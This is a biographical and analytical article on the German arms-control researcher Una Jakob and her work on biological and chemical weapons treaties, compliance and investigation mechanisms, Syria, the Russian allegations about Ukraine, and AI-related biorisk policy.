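# Una Jakob: career and work on chemical and biological weapons arms control

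## Education, doctorate and career at PRIF

Una Jakob is a German political scientist who works on the control of biological and chemical weapons. She is a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, in German HSFK), a member of the Leibniz Association, and heads its research group Biological and Chemical Disarmament and Security. *Biography Dr. Una JAKOB*, from October 2025, and the contributor notes of *Demo Unit*, a page of a non-proliferation e-learning site that was online in June 2026, use this name for the group. An older name, Biological and Chemical Weapons Control, appears for instance in the April 2024 version of her PRIF staff page, *Dr Una Jakob*.

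### The treaties

Most of Jakob's work concerns three treaties and the norms behind them, the shared standards of what states may not do. PRIF's *Research Group Biological and Chemical Weapons Control* describes these norms as "solid and near-universal" for now, though political and technological developments put them under strain. The oldest of the treaties, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but does not forbid states to make or keep them. Many states also joined with the reservation that they would respond in kind if an enemy used such weapons first, so for decades the protocol was little more than a ban on first use.

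The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, keeping or passing on biological agents and toxins for anything but peaceful purposes. It had 183 member states in 2021, according to Forschung Frankfurt (2021), the research magazine of Goethe University. The BWC has no agreed procedures for verifying that members comply, no inspectors and no binding duty to declare laboratories. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

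The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has much better means of checking compliance than the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Members must declare their stocks and the relevant parts of their chemical industry, and they must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. States still dispute the inspectors' findings, but there is no comparable body for biological weapons. According to The Trench, a disarmament research initiative, the Ad Hoc Group negotiating a binding protocol to the BWC failed in 2001. When Jakob joined PRIF a year later, she therefore faced the problem of how states could judge compliance with a ban they had no agreed means of checking.

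### Training, posts and names

Jakob studied political science and English at Goethe University Frankfurt and spent the academic year 1998–1999 as an Erasmus student at the National University of Ireland in Galway. She finished her studies in 2002 with the *Staatsexamen*, the state examination for secondary school teachers, in both subjects. According to the CV on PRIF's staff page, she became a research associate at the institute that year and has worked there ever since.

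Jakob received her doctorate (Dr. phil.) from Goethe University in 2018, sixteen years into the job. By then she had already published on three of the BWC's review conferences, where members assess the treaty about every five years. She has also advised the German delegation at BWC conferences, according to *From biological disarmament to biosecurity*, a project page of the Frankfurt research centre Normative Orders. Since 2022 she has led the project on compliance and enforcement in CBWNet, a joint undertaking of four German research institutions. Since 2023 she has co-headed the biological and chemical weapons group in CNTR, the cluster in which PRIF works with natural and technical scientists. By April 2024, PRIF's website listed her as head of a research group in its International Security department.

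Jakob has published under three surnames: Becker until 2008, Becker-Jakob from 2008 to 2019, and Jakob since 2019. In 2008 she signed an article in the journal *Security Studies* as Becker and a book chapter on technology and nuclear arms control as Becker-Jakob. In 2019 a paper on chemical weapons in Syria appeared under Becker-Jakob and her doctoral book under Jakob. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), to whose yearbook she has contributed, has two author pages for her, *Una Becker-Jakob* and *Dr Una Jakob*.

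### Why some states press for disarmament

Her doctoral research was about why democracies differed in their support for arms control, not about biological or chemical weapons as such. PRIF researchers were working on a broader version of this question when she arrived or soon after. According to the theory of the democratic peace, democracies are averse to war, careful with money and inclined to cooperate, so all of them should favour arms control. In the 1990s, some plainly did not.

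PRIF's *Antinomies of Democratic Arms Control in the 1990s*, a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), compared ten democracies, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland and Canada, in eight fields ranging from nuclear disarmament and test bans to landmines and small arms. The term "antinomies" in the title means that democracies do have the traits the theory ascribes to them, but each trait can lead to more than one policy. Fear of casualties, for instance, can be a reason for a disarmament treaty or for weapons that keep a country's own soldiers at a safe distance.

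Jakob, then still named Becker, wrote about democratic government and nuclear arms control with her PRIF colleagues Harald Müller and Simone Wisotzki in the 2008 article "Democracy and Nuclear Arms Control – Destiny or Ambiguity?". A German chapter by the same three, published a year earlier, dealt with why some democracies insist on freedom of action in this field while others bind themselves by treaty.

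She had studied Ireland first, and alone. *Abrüstungsaktivist Irland* ("Disarmament activist Ireland"; Becker 2003), a report from the same DFG project, brought together a record that scholars had previously studied only in parts. Between 1958 and 1961 the Irish foreign minister Frank Aiken pursued an initiative at the United Nations against the spread of nuclear weapons, which gave the impetus for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In 1998 Ireland initiated the New Agenda Coalition, seven states that wanted a world free of nuclear weapons. At the NPT review conference of 2000 the coalition got the nuclear powers to accept an "unequivocal undertaking" to disarm. Between these initiatives, Irish diplomats had worked in small steps with like-minded states, often as mediators. The report set out to explain why Irish policy hardly changed even though Ireland joined the European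 Community in 1973, the Cold War ended and governments changed.

Becker found none of the usual explanations adequate. If Ireland had wanted power, a nuclear programme of its own would have served it better, and its technical and financial means for one were no worse than North Korea's. A state worried about its security would have joined NATO, but Ireland declined the alliance's 1949 invitation. Ireland's location puts it under NATO's nuclear umbrella anyway, but a government that valued this protection would hardly have kept offending its potential protectors by demanding that they disarm.

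Prestige looks like a more promising explanation, since Irish diplomats did earn a good reputation in the field. But much of their work was tedious bridge-building that few people noticed, and Ireland could have won at least as much applause with less effort by leading the non-aligned states in making sweeping demands. Domestic pressure is part of the explanation. A protest movement stopped a planned nuclear power station in the south-east of the country, and the British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, across the Irish Sea, helped keep the public alert to nuclear safety. On disarmament, though, the Irish media reported little, officials made decisions largely out of public view, and Becker saw no influence from the public. Democracy cannot be the whole explanation either, because Ireland did more than democracies usually do.

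That left what she called state identity, which she defined as the frame of reference within which a government can formulate foreign policy at all. It determines which aims and strategies a government can consider and how it ranks its preferences. She distinguished it from national identity, which belongs to a group of people who feel that they have something in common and tie this to a territory. State identity includes identification with the institutions of an existing state. The difference matters in Ireland, where until 1998 the constitution defined the national territory as the whole island, while the state governed 26 of its 32 counties. The hope of reunification contributed considerably to Ireland's refusal to join NATO.

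On this account, identity shapes policy in a democracy through politicians. They grew up with that identity and need votes, so they choose strategies that seem to fit it. Voters don't have to demand anything, since politicians need only guess what voters would expect or tolerate.

Becker looked for Irish state identity in the founding of the state, its leading figures, and experiences that its citizens remember as traumatic or heroic. After centuries of British rule, Ireland needed to show that it made its own decisions. It had kept British administrative structures, its culture was close to Britain's, and its economy depended on Britain, so foreign policy offered the best chance to be different. Military neutrality became the core of that policy. The war of independence and the civil war that followed strengthened a preference for peaceful means. Aiken, a former independence fighter, had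 enough standing to run foreign policy much as he liked, and later governments continued his disarmament policy as a legacy from a golden age. An Irish historian told Becker in an interview: "Neutrality is the implementation of independence, disarmament the implementation of neutrality."

The most telling evidence in the report is a parliamentary dispute in spring 1995 over whether Ireland should support an indefinite or a limited extension of the NPT. The governing parties, Fine Gael and Labour, supported an indefinite extension, while Fianna Fáil, in opposition, was against it. Becker suspected party tactics, since Fianna Fáil had supported an indefinite extension while in office. Yet both sides appealed to Aiken's tradition and to Ireland's special responsibility for the treaty, as one would expect if identity sets the terms in which Irish politicians can argue. The dispute is weaker evidence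 about what causes their positions, because politicians also use a popular tradition to defend what they have decided on other grounds.

Two more doubts seem fair. Ruling out each rival motive separately does not rule out a combination of them, and Becker herself accepted that domestic interests and democracy played some part. The argument may also be circular, because it treats Aiken's initiative both as a product of Irish identity and as one of the experiences that formed it. Becker's account avoids this problem if it is read as a sequence. Ireland first needed to show its independence and did so through disarmament, and its success then made disarmament part of how the Irish saw their state. Other governments also came to expect this of Ireland, which Becker described using a second concept, role, meaning an actor's function among others, which those others help to define. Irish ministers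 knew about these expectations. In 1980 the foreign minister argued in parliament for realistic proposals on the grounds that "We have a reputation for being a realistic country".

Germany wanted nuclear disarmament but would not lead, out of regard for its nuclear-armed allies and its own nuclear industry. In the report, Becker also advised Germany to back a country without such ties, and in particular to vote for the New Agenda Coalition's resolutions at the UN, on which it had abstained in 2002 and 2003. She pointed out that Canada, a NATO member like Germany, had voted for them.

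### The book on Ireland and Canada

Springer VS published Jakob's 362-page doctoral book, *Die Abrüstungs- und Nichtverbreitungspolitik Irlands und Kanadas* ("The disarmament and non-proliferation policy of Ireland and Canada"), in a PRIF series (Jakob, 2019). Jakob studied what part state identity played in shaping the two countries' policies by examining both the policies and the public and official discourse that went with them.

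The subtitle includes the term "constructivist analysis". Constructivists in international relations hold that a state's interests cannot be inferred from its army, wealth or location, so two states with similar means may behave quite differently. In their view, interests are shaped by people's shared ideas about who they are, what a state like theirs does and what others expect of it. Constructivist researchers therefore pay close attention to how governments explain and justify their actions, and to where those justifications come from.

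This last possibility makes Ireland and Canada a useful pair. PRIF found that they and Sweden were the most active of the ten democracies in the earlier project, and its researchers traced how a "proactive imperative" for disarmament had developed in all three. But Ireland is a small neutral state, and Canada belongs to NATO, which relies on nuclear weapons. If both are unusually active, neutrality cannot be the general explanation. In the ten-country comparison, NATO membership did make states without nuclear weapons more restrained on nuclear disarmament, though not on arms control overall.

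Jakob had already written about Canada in 2013. Her chapter "Canada: standing on guard for international law and human security?", published as Becker-Jakob, appeared in *The Militant Face of Democracy*, a volume on democracies and military force that also has chapters on the United States and France. In the same year, she and three co-authors published a chapter on Canada, Germany and Sweden as "good international citizens", a phrase she had used for Ireland ten years earlier.

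Jakob concludes in the book that identity substantially shaped policy in both countries. It did so through the culture of the disarmament bureaucracy, meaning the habits and shared assumptions of the officials in charge. This culture translated identity into policy either directly or through path dependence, where an early choice makes similar later ones more likely because expertise and reputation have built up around it.

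This improves on the 2003 argument, in which politicians anticipated the wishes of a public that, by Becker's own account, rarely discussed disarmament. Officials who stay in post while governments change are a more convincing explanation for continuity. This explanation also fits what PRIF reported from the ten-country project, that departmental bureaucracies largely made arms control policy while considering what the public would prefer. A study of two very active states cannot show by itself that a state with a different self-image would have done less. However, the wider project included less active states, and there too identity and role were the most plausible explanation for most countries and most kinds of weapons.

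## Publications on compliance with the bans and investigation of violations

While Jakob was still working on Ireland and Canada, she began to write about how states can uphold a ban when they can seldom prove a violation and often cannot agree on how to respond to one. Most of these publications concern biological weapons, and she wrote many of them with colleagues.

### An interim mechanism for the BWC

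After the protocol to the BWC failed in 2001, researchers and governments proposed various stopgaps. Jakob assessed them with Harald Müller, who headed PRIF for 20 years, and Carmen Wunderlich in *Impulse für das Biowaffenregime* ("New impetus for the biological weapons regime"; Becker, Müller and Wunderlich 2005). They found useful ideas in the proposals but thought most had no political chance. They also made their case in English that year, in the *Nonproliferation Review* article *While Waiting for the Protocol*.

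They blamed the failure of the protocol mainly on the United States. The US government did not believe that compliance with the BWC could be verified, and it feared for the trade secrets of its pharmaceutical industry. It also did not want outside scrutiny of its biodefence programme. They thought this programme often operated at the edge of what the treaty allows, or beyond it. They still considered the protocol's compliance procedures the best solution, but they expected no agreement soon and worried that states would meanwhile act on suspicion alone.

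In their view, verification is only one part of dealing with a violation. Someone must also judge the evidence and how serious the breach is, give the accused state a chance to correct it, and decide what to do if it refuses. A government that still has doubts after consultations under the BWC may be reluctant to accuse another in the Security Council, which leaves the suspicion unresolved. They wanted the UN Secretary-General to handle an intermediate stage between the two. The Secretary-General could already investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not their development or production.

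Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring any threat to international peace before the Council. The authors inferred that he may also gather the information he needs for this. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary-General learns of a suspicion. Either his own experts notice a pattern in open sources, or a state that has tried consultations without success tells him what it knows.
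2. The experts examine the accuser's material, open sources and what they learn through informal contacts. They cannot inspect sites unless the suspected state agrees or the Council orders it.
3. If they find no serious violation, the Secretary-General informs the accuser and can let the matter rest.
4. If the suspicion hardens, the accuser can go to the Council or leave this to the Secretary-General. Once he invokes Article 99, the Council's president must call a meeting on the matter.

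A state under suspicion could also start the procedure to clear its name.

All this requires scientists, but in May 2005 the UN's disarmament department employed no trained biologists. The plan therefore included a unit of 20 to 25 people in the department, with at least eight posts for biology. It also included expanding the BWC's confidence-building measures, which are declarations about such things as high-risk research and biodefence sites, and letting the department analyse them. Too few members submitted these declarations, and nobody could check them. The last part of the plan was to turn the BWC's ban on making and passing on biological weapons into customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

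Without that last part, the Secretary-General could investigate states that had never accepted the ban on possession. The authors replied that Article 99 covers threats to peace and not only breaches of treaties, and that the Council had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction such a threat in 1992 and 2004. They conceded that their unit might look too small for its task, but a larger body would have needed the Council's approval, and they did not expect the United States to agree. New posts needed only a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly's budget procedure, where no state has a veto, and sympathetic states could help pay for them.

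The plan would have only partly avoided the veto, since the Council would still have decided on compulsory inspections and penalties. But no permanent member could have stopped independent experts from assessing an accusation, and their assessment would have made a well-founded one harder to suppress. The gap remained almost twenty years later. In *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024) noted that the Secretary-General's mandate covered only the use of such weapons and that he had no standing investigation staff.

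### Three review conferences and a dispute about fairness

The BWC's sixth review conference ended on 8 December 2006 with a final declaration, the first since 1996. In *Licht am Ende des Tunnels?* ("Light at the end of the tunnel?"), Becker (2007) considered the conference a success after the collapse of 2001. Members had reviewed the whole treaty, agreed on annual meetings until 2010 and set up a small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. But she thought the conference had done much less to give states reliable grounds for trusting one another, which is also a purpose of arms control. Members had tacitly agreed not to raise verification, and Becker thought this had made the other results possible.

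She advised members to use the annual meetings to agree on binding recommendations about matters such as laboratory safety and national implementation. They could also use the treaty's consultation procedure for any problem, not just grave accusations, and hold exercises for the experts who would investigate an alleged attack. In a change from the 2005 proposal, she now thought that a return to the protocol approach was neither feasible nor desirable, and that states would have to find new approaches to verification in the long run.

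In *Notions of Justice in the Biological Weapons Control Regime*, Becker-Jakob (2011) examined what states believe they are entitled to as a possible reason why members had found compliance so hard to discuss. She distinguished such justice claims from interests, by which she meant security, power and economic advantage. The distinction matters for compliance because states are unlikely to accept checks they regard as unfair, for instance if the same standards do not apply to everyone.

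Becker-Jakob described two conflicts among BWC members, one over verification and the other over technology. In 2001 the United States ended years of negotiation on verification by rejecting any legally binding addition to the treaty. The way members then arrived at a programme of annual meetings caused new resentment, although the meetings improved the atmosphere. The conflict over technology arises because the BWC obliges members both to prevent the spread of biological weapons and to cooperate in the peaceful use of biology. Much of the same equipment and knowledge can be used for either weapons or peaceful work, so a government that refuses an export can cite the first duty and the buyer the second. Developed and developing countries are usually on opposite sides.

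She analysed 75 statements by 17 states, including the United States, Russia, Germany, India, Iran and Cuba, at five review conferences between 1980 and 2006 to find out how far ideas of justice enter into these conflicts. She used a list of about 50 signal terms to find relevant passages. Such an analysis can show which states appeal to fairness and on which issues, but it is weaker evidence of their motives, since diplomats may also appeal to fairness to defend their state's interests.

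In 2007, Becker-Jakob criticised BWC members for concentrating on problems outside relations between states. Before the seventh review conference in December 2011, she pointed out that even the small secretariat depended on a new decision there. In *Balanced Minimalism* (2013), her report on the outcome, she concluded that the existing framework dealt with relevant issues but left little room for immediate improvement. She called for some short-term actions and a strategic dialogue, partly to preserve the BWC's role as the only multilateral forum for biological disarmament.

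At the ninth conference, in 2022, members put compliance and verification on the agenda of a new working group. They had not discussed verification in substance at official meetings since 2001. Dando and Whitby (2024) report that the conference's president, Leonardo Bencini, said no issue would be excluded, including legally binding measures. Jakob and colleagues called the decision a positive step but saw many obstacles to new negotiations. States disagreed fundamentally about whether the relevant biological activities can be verified and what verification should achieve, and they lacked sound assessments of which methods would work. Members also failed to agree on a final declaration in 2022, which they had managed in 2006 by avoiding verification. By the standard Jakob applied in 2007, the 2022 conference still did more to address the treaty's central weakness.

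### Chemical weapons in Syria

The chemical attacks in Syria tested the CWC, a much better equipped treaty than the BWC. Jakob wrote about these attacks in several papers between 2018 and 2020. She returned to them in a 2021 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) with Wunderlich and Müller, her co-authors of 2005. *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* compared the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

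A UN team confirmed the use of chemical weapons in four cases in Syria in 2013, though it had no mandate to name the perpetrators. Syria then joined the CWC under a joint Russian and American initiative, and all its declared stocks were destroyed. After more attacks, the Security Council created a joint body of the UN and the OPCW in 2015 to identify those responsible, which attributed four attacks to the Syrian army and two to the Islamic State group. Russia vetoed its extension in 2017. CWC members then voted in 2018 to set up a team within the OPCW for the same task. In April 2020 that team held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. Syria and Russia rejected both the team's legitimacy and its findings.

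Wunderlich and colleagues considered several ways of responding:

- **The CWC's own procedures.** Members can refer a grave case to the conference of all member states and from there to the UN. For years they preferred to create new instruments because they feared the political risks of using the existing ones. Using these procedures shows determination but deepens the split in the OPCW. If members leave them unused, violators may conclude that they have nothing to fear.
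- **Force.** The United States, France and the United Kingdom carried out air strikes against Syrian targets before the OPCW had confirmed the attacks they were punishing. The authors thought that this hardly strengthened the organisation's authority.
- **Action against individuals.** A French-led initiative publicises the names of people and entities linked to the Syrian programme and places them under sanctions. National courts can also prosecute suspects, and a UN body set up in 2016 collects evidence for them. The International Criminal Court would need a referral from the Security Council.

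The authors had no doubt that states must punish violations and restore compliance, but left open whether the available means would be enough. They described the norm against chemical weapons as "bruised but intact" because no government had admitted using them or tried to justify doing so.

The authors conclude from the comparison with the other treaties that a measure's success depends less on its type than on whether states, especially great powers, want it to work. Nuclear inspectors have good tools, yet enforcement fails when great powers protect their partners. BWC members are divided over whether to create such tools at all.

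This view is gloomier than the one in 2005, when the same three authors designed a procedure to work despite great-power disagreement. They did not give up on that idea. For the BWC they again suggested recognising the ban on possession as customary law, and they wanted to explore whether criminal law could help secure compliance without the Council. As first steps they proposed better confidence-building measures and an international summit on biosecurity. These would make accusations easier to assess, but if the authors' diagnosis is right, they would do little against a violator with a powerful protector.

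### How the UN investigates an alleged attack

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM) is the only international means of establishing the facts about alleged biological attacks, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The General Assembly created it in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. Jakob's 2024 report on the mechanism draws partly on research for CBWNet. Her co-authors, Stefan Kloth and Ines Mergler, work at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, which runs a project to strengthen it.

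Any UN member can ask for an investigation by giving the Secretary-General credible information that an attack may have taken place. The Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours, with help from expert consultants if necessary, and may refuse only in a few circumstances, such as insufficient evidence or danger to the team. The Security Council has no formal role and cannot veto a mission. According to Jakob's paper *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control* (2020), there were too few solid indications of an attack to start the procedure for Covid-19.

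A team should set out within 48 hours of the decision. It interviews victims and witnesses on site and takes samples, which two laboratories analyse separately. If their results differ, a third can examine the samples. The team's report then goes to the Secretary-General and all UN members.

The Secretary-General picks the team and the laboratories from a roster of people and institutions that governments have nominated. In July 2026 the roster listed 649 qualified experts for missions, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). It had 92 laboratories in November 2024.

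Since 1987 the UN has used the mechanism for new investigations of alleged chemical attacks in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013. The Azerbaijani case is an example of a state clearing its name, as proposed for the BWC in 2005. Armenia, which Azerbaijan had accused, requested the investigation itself, and the team found no evidence of chemical weapons. Nobody has yet used the mechanism for an alleged biological attack.

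A biological case would be harder to investigate. Jakob and colleagues pointed out that bacteria, viruses and toxins occur in nature, so finding them at a site does not prove an attack. Even a genetically modified pathogen may have escaped from a legitimate laboratory. Investigators must look for other signs, such as an unusual season, place or group of patients. They may also have to work alongside doctors and police who are investigating the same outbreak for different purposes. Artificial intelligence could help them sort open-source data, but it could also help others spread false accounts of what happened. Outsiders cannot easily see how new automated laboratory tests produce their results, and a government could use this to dispute a result it dislikes.

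The mechanism's first practical weakness is that it depends on the host country, which can keep the team out. In Syria, five months passed between the start of the procedure and the team's departure. As of November 2024, Western European and allied countries had nominated 47 of the 92 laboratories on the roster, and Latin America and the Caribbean only one. This imbalance could make it easier to dismiss a finding as Western. Training had also fallen far short of the need, as the roster listed more than 600 experts and changed frequently.

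### Objections to the mechanism

Russia has raised the most far-reaching objections. From 2020 to 2022 it submitted draft resolutions calling for a review of the mechanism's guidelines, arguing that they dated from the 1980s and that technology had since advanced. In the 2020 draft, it also stated that only the BWC framework should deal with alleged biological attacks. This would have given the Security Council, and therefore its veto-holding members, control over investigations.

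Jakob and colleagues replied that the guidelines already allow the Secretary-General to revise them and that experts had updated the appendices in 2007. They added that the guidelines' general wording makes them adaptable and that the guidelines had worked in Syria and in a large exercise. They regarded the mechanism's independence from the Council as one of its greatest assets. Iran took a similar view, voting for the Russian draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Council, which it considered too dominated by Western states.

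All three drafts failed. In 2022, 30 states voted for the Russian text, 65 voted against it and 77 abstained. The abstentions suggest that the mechanism's active defenders are a minority in the UN, though the states that abstained do not necessarily oppose it. Russia's point about technology also has some merit, since the 2024 report itself describes many new scientific problems. In response, the report proposes keeping skills and equipment up to date without reopening the rules, which seems prudent because the mechanism could lose its independence in a renegotiation.

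Many non-aligned states have long played down the mechanism's role in the BWC, presumably, the authors thought, because they feared it would distract from their goal of a comprehensive, legally binding agreement. The report does not treat the mechanism, which could only investigate use, as a substitute for such an agreement. The authors considered a legally binding verification system a possible way to increase confidence in the treaty, but they saw little prospect of one soon and argued that states should look after the instruments they have.

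They therefore recommended that UN members provide reliable funding, nominate more people from underrepresented regions and resist attempts to weaken the mechanism politically. UNODA should continue training and exercises and plan with health and police organisations for parallel investigations. Researchers should study how technical and political changes affect the mechanism. The authors also discussed a proposal by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, for a separate UN body to examine outbreaks of unknown origin when there is too little evidence of an attack to justify a UNSGM mission. They agreed that this gap exists but thought the proposal's feasibility needed more discussion.

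### A simulated plague outbreak

Jakob, Kloth and Mergler also co-wrote, with seven others, a July 2025 article on the exercise to which their report refers. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse et al., 2025) describes a two-part exercise that Germany hosted. The virtual planning part took place in September 2020, and a ten-day field exercise in Berlin, delayed by the pandemic, followed in September 2022. The simulated team consisted of 19 experts from 16 countries.

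The scenario was an outbreak of plague in a fictional country, mainly among refugees. The bacterium was resistant to many drugs and spread from person to person. The government suspected that a hostile neighbour had attacked its refugee reception centres, and asked the Secretary-General to investigate. The team had to cross difficult borders, negotiate with officials, deal with the press and work through interpreters before its head presented an interim report. Ten observers, coordinated by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, evaluated its work.

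Brackmann and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was ready for use and that the training had been successful, since the team understood the procedure well. They also found weaknesses in mission planning, the chain of command and familiarity with technical equipment. The experts needed clearer priorities for taking samples and more skill in interviewing, and they did not know enough about how the UN's internal task force would support them. The observers recommended training for dealing with pressure on social media. The exercise led to new courses on sampling, investigative interviewing and shipping infectious material.

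These findings are useful, but they are not an independent test of readiness. Everyone who wrote the article had helped organise or evaluate the exercise, and UNODA had chosen the participants partly because they had already attended its basic course. The exercise also could not show whether a team can leave within 48 hours, because there were two years between planning and deployment. Above all, the fictional government had asked for the investigation, whereas a real one might refuse entry or control what the team sees. The Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations*, on a meeting held in December 2025, recommends that planners assume such difficult conditions from the start.

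Training has continued on a small scale. According to UNODA, 16 experts attended the basic course in Johannesburg in July 2026, the seventh since 2022. Brackmann and colleagues had urged more frequent field exercises, after an eight-year gap between the first large one in 2014 and the one in Berlin. UNODA scheduled a pilot simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

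## Research projects, networks and advisory work

Jakob has regularly taken part in BWC conferences in Geneva since 2004 and has advised the German delegation there. Most of her projects and advisory posts deal with the problem that the same biology can protect people's health or serve a weapons programme, which is also a difficulty at those conferences.

### Between disarmament and public health

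Her observations in Geneva contributed to the Normative Orders project *From biological disarmament to biosecurity*, which was due to end in autumn 2017. Harald Müller led the project and Jakob was its researcher. They examined how biological weapons control had changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. One possibility was "securitization", in which governments come to treat disease and laboratory research as security threats. The other was "humanization", in which weapons control becomes a matter of public health, laboratory safety and the fight against infectious disease.

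The project confirmed that diplomats increasingly discussed biological weapons in humanitarian terms. According to Normative Orders, it also found that they played health and security aims off against each other in negotiations, which made the control of biological weapons less effective and less stable. This may happen in the conflict over technology among BWC members, where a government that wants fewer export controls can argue that they keep equipment from hospitals and vaccine makers, while one that wants to keep the controls can argue that the equipment could be used to make weapons.

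Jakob wrote in *Risks from the laboratory* (2021) that over 20 years states had largely sidelined binding measures for transparency and verification, and had concentrated instead on national preparedness for biological risks of every kind, from natural outbreaks to attacks. It is less clear that the health agenda caused states to sideline these measures. The United States rejected the verification protocol in 2001 for other reasons, and members may have turned to health and laboratory safety because they could still agree on those topics. This explanation fits Jakob's own account that the 2006 review conference succeeded because nobody raised verification.

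Two of her 2020 papers also deal with the overlap of health and security. The one on Covid-19 relates the pandemic to biological weapons control, biosecurity and global health. *Norm Conflicts in Global Health* is about Indonesia's decision in 2007 to stop sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO). Companies could use the samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford, and its government claimed rights over viruses found on its territory. Other governments replied that withholding samples endangered everyone. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework that links virus sharing to vaccine access. No one was accused of making weapons, but the dispute resembles the one in the BWC because in both, one side appeals to fairness and the other to common safety.

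### CBWNet and the allegations about Ukraine

PRIF's three partners in CBWNet are the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) and the Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre (ZNF), both at the University of Hamburg, and the chair of public and international law at the University of Giessen. According to IFSH's *The CBW network for a comprehensive reinforcement of norms*, the network's researchers study how states challenge the norms against chemical and biological weapons, and how new technology, international tensions and terrorism could affect those norms. Where they find a norm under strain, they propose ways to strengthen it. The federal research ministry funded the project from April 2022 to March 2026 and has approved further funding until 2028.

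Jakob leads the work on compliance and enforcement, on which the 2024 report about the UNSGM was partly based. The work covers actual violations, unproven allegations and disinformation campaigns. According to PRIF, the research is about how these affect the norms, how states should respond, and which political, legal and technical means could improve compliance.

The researchers wrote about a case of this kind before the funding began. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that laboratories there were developing biological weapons with American support. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme. On 22 March, Jakob and seven co-authors published "Russian allegations of biological weapons activities in Ukraine" on PRIF's blog. The co-authors included Alexander Kelle of IFSH, Gunnar Jeremias of ZNF and Thilo Marauhn of Giessen,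 so all four institutions took part.

Such a claim is difficult to settle under the BWC. The treaty allows work on dangerous pathogens for peaceful purposes, so compliance depends on the purpose of the work, and finding a pathogen in a laboratory proves little. The accused state can invite visitors, but its accuser can always reply that the state removed the evidence before they arrived.

Russia then used both of the treaty's own procedures. A consultative meeting of the members in September 2022 ended without agreement, and in November the Security Council voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation. Under the procedure that Jakob, Müller and Wunderlich designed in 2005, either Russia or Ukraine could have asked the Secretary-General's experts to assess the claim. Russia might well have rejected their findings, as it did with those on Syria, but other governments would have had an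 independent assessment.

The group published a second analysis in September 2022, this one on allegations about chemical weapons in the same war. In 2023 Jakob and nine co-authors wrote a chapter on arms control and disinformation for the *Friedensgutachten*, an annual report by German peace research institutes.

### CNTR and artificial intelligence in biology

In CNTR, political scientists work with biologists, chemists, physicists, engineers and computer scientists, because judging what a laboratory or a new technique could be used for requires technical as well as political knowledge. According to the cluster's annual publication, the CNTR Monitor, PRIF set up CNTR with the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Giessen, and the Federal Foreign Office supports it.

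Since 2023, Jakob and the chemist Peter R. Schreiner have headed the cluster's group on biological and chemical weapons. The group follows scientific developments that could make misuse easier and looks for others that could help contain risks, counter disinformation or check compliance.

The first issue of the *CNTR Monitor*, *Perspectives on Dual Use*, appeared in November 2024. Jakob wrote its annex on the treaties covering biological weapons. Kadri Reis wrote the three chapters on biology, including *Technological Implications of AI in Biorisk*.

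Reis distinguishes three kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) that could pose a risk. Large language models can gather scattered knowledge and explain it to people with little training, so more people may be able to cause harm. Biological design tools, which predict or generate proteins and genetic sequences, may increase the harm a biological agent can do. AI that plans experiments and runs laboratory robots could reduce the need for practical skill. Reis adds that the boundaries between the three are blurring.

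By 2024, some tests had found that language models did not significantly increase the risk, but critics disputed the studies' design and statistics. Reis adds that the public evidence may be biased, because researchers who find that a model is dangerous may decide not to publish. The models tested were much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the reassuring results provide little evidence about the current risk.

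Reis's more lasting point is about the step from a computer file to a physical agent. Companies that sell synthetic DNA compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens, and a newly designed protein might pass this check because it resembles nothing on the list. The chapter therefore discusses better screening of orders and customers, testing AI models before release, and restricting access to the most powerful ones. AI can also aid defence by helping to detect unusual outbreaks and sometimes tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it, although a careful designer could disguise the signs.

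The second issue, from November 2025, focused on AI in global security. *CNTR Monitor 2025* (2025), a page by the Darmstadt research group PEASEC, lists three themes: military planning, dual-use risks in fields such as biotechnology and chemical synthesis, and the use of AI to verify arms control agreements. The issue also covers DNA synthesis and "mirror life", as PRIF announced in *Wie KI die globale Sicherheit beeinflusst* (2025). Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature.

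### The German working group

Jakob has also co-convened the German working group on the disarmament and non-proliferation of biological and chemical weapons since at least 2017. She and colleagues in Darmstadt and Hamburg organise its annual meetings, where researchers in the life sciences, law and the social sciences meet people from ministries, government agencies, the Bundestag and the armed forces.

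This work brings her close to the officials whose policy she studies, and an adviser may come to share the habits and assumptions that her doctoral book describes. She has still taken part in public assessments of German policy. In 2023 she and 13 others wrote a study for Greenpeace on whether Germany's arms control initiatives had succeeded.

### Dual-use research

In April 2021 Jakob joined the Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research, which advises the DFG and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. Her article *Risks from the laboratory*, published that year in Goethe University's research magazine, explains the problem the committee deals with.

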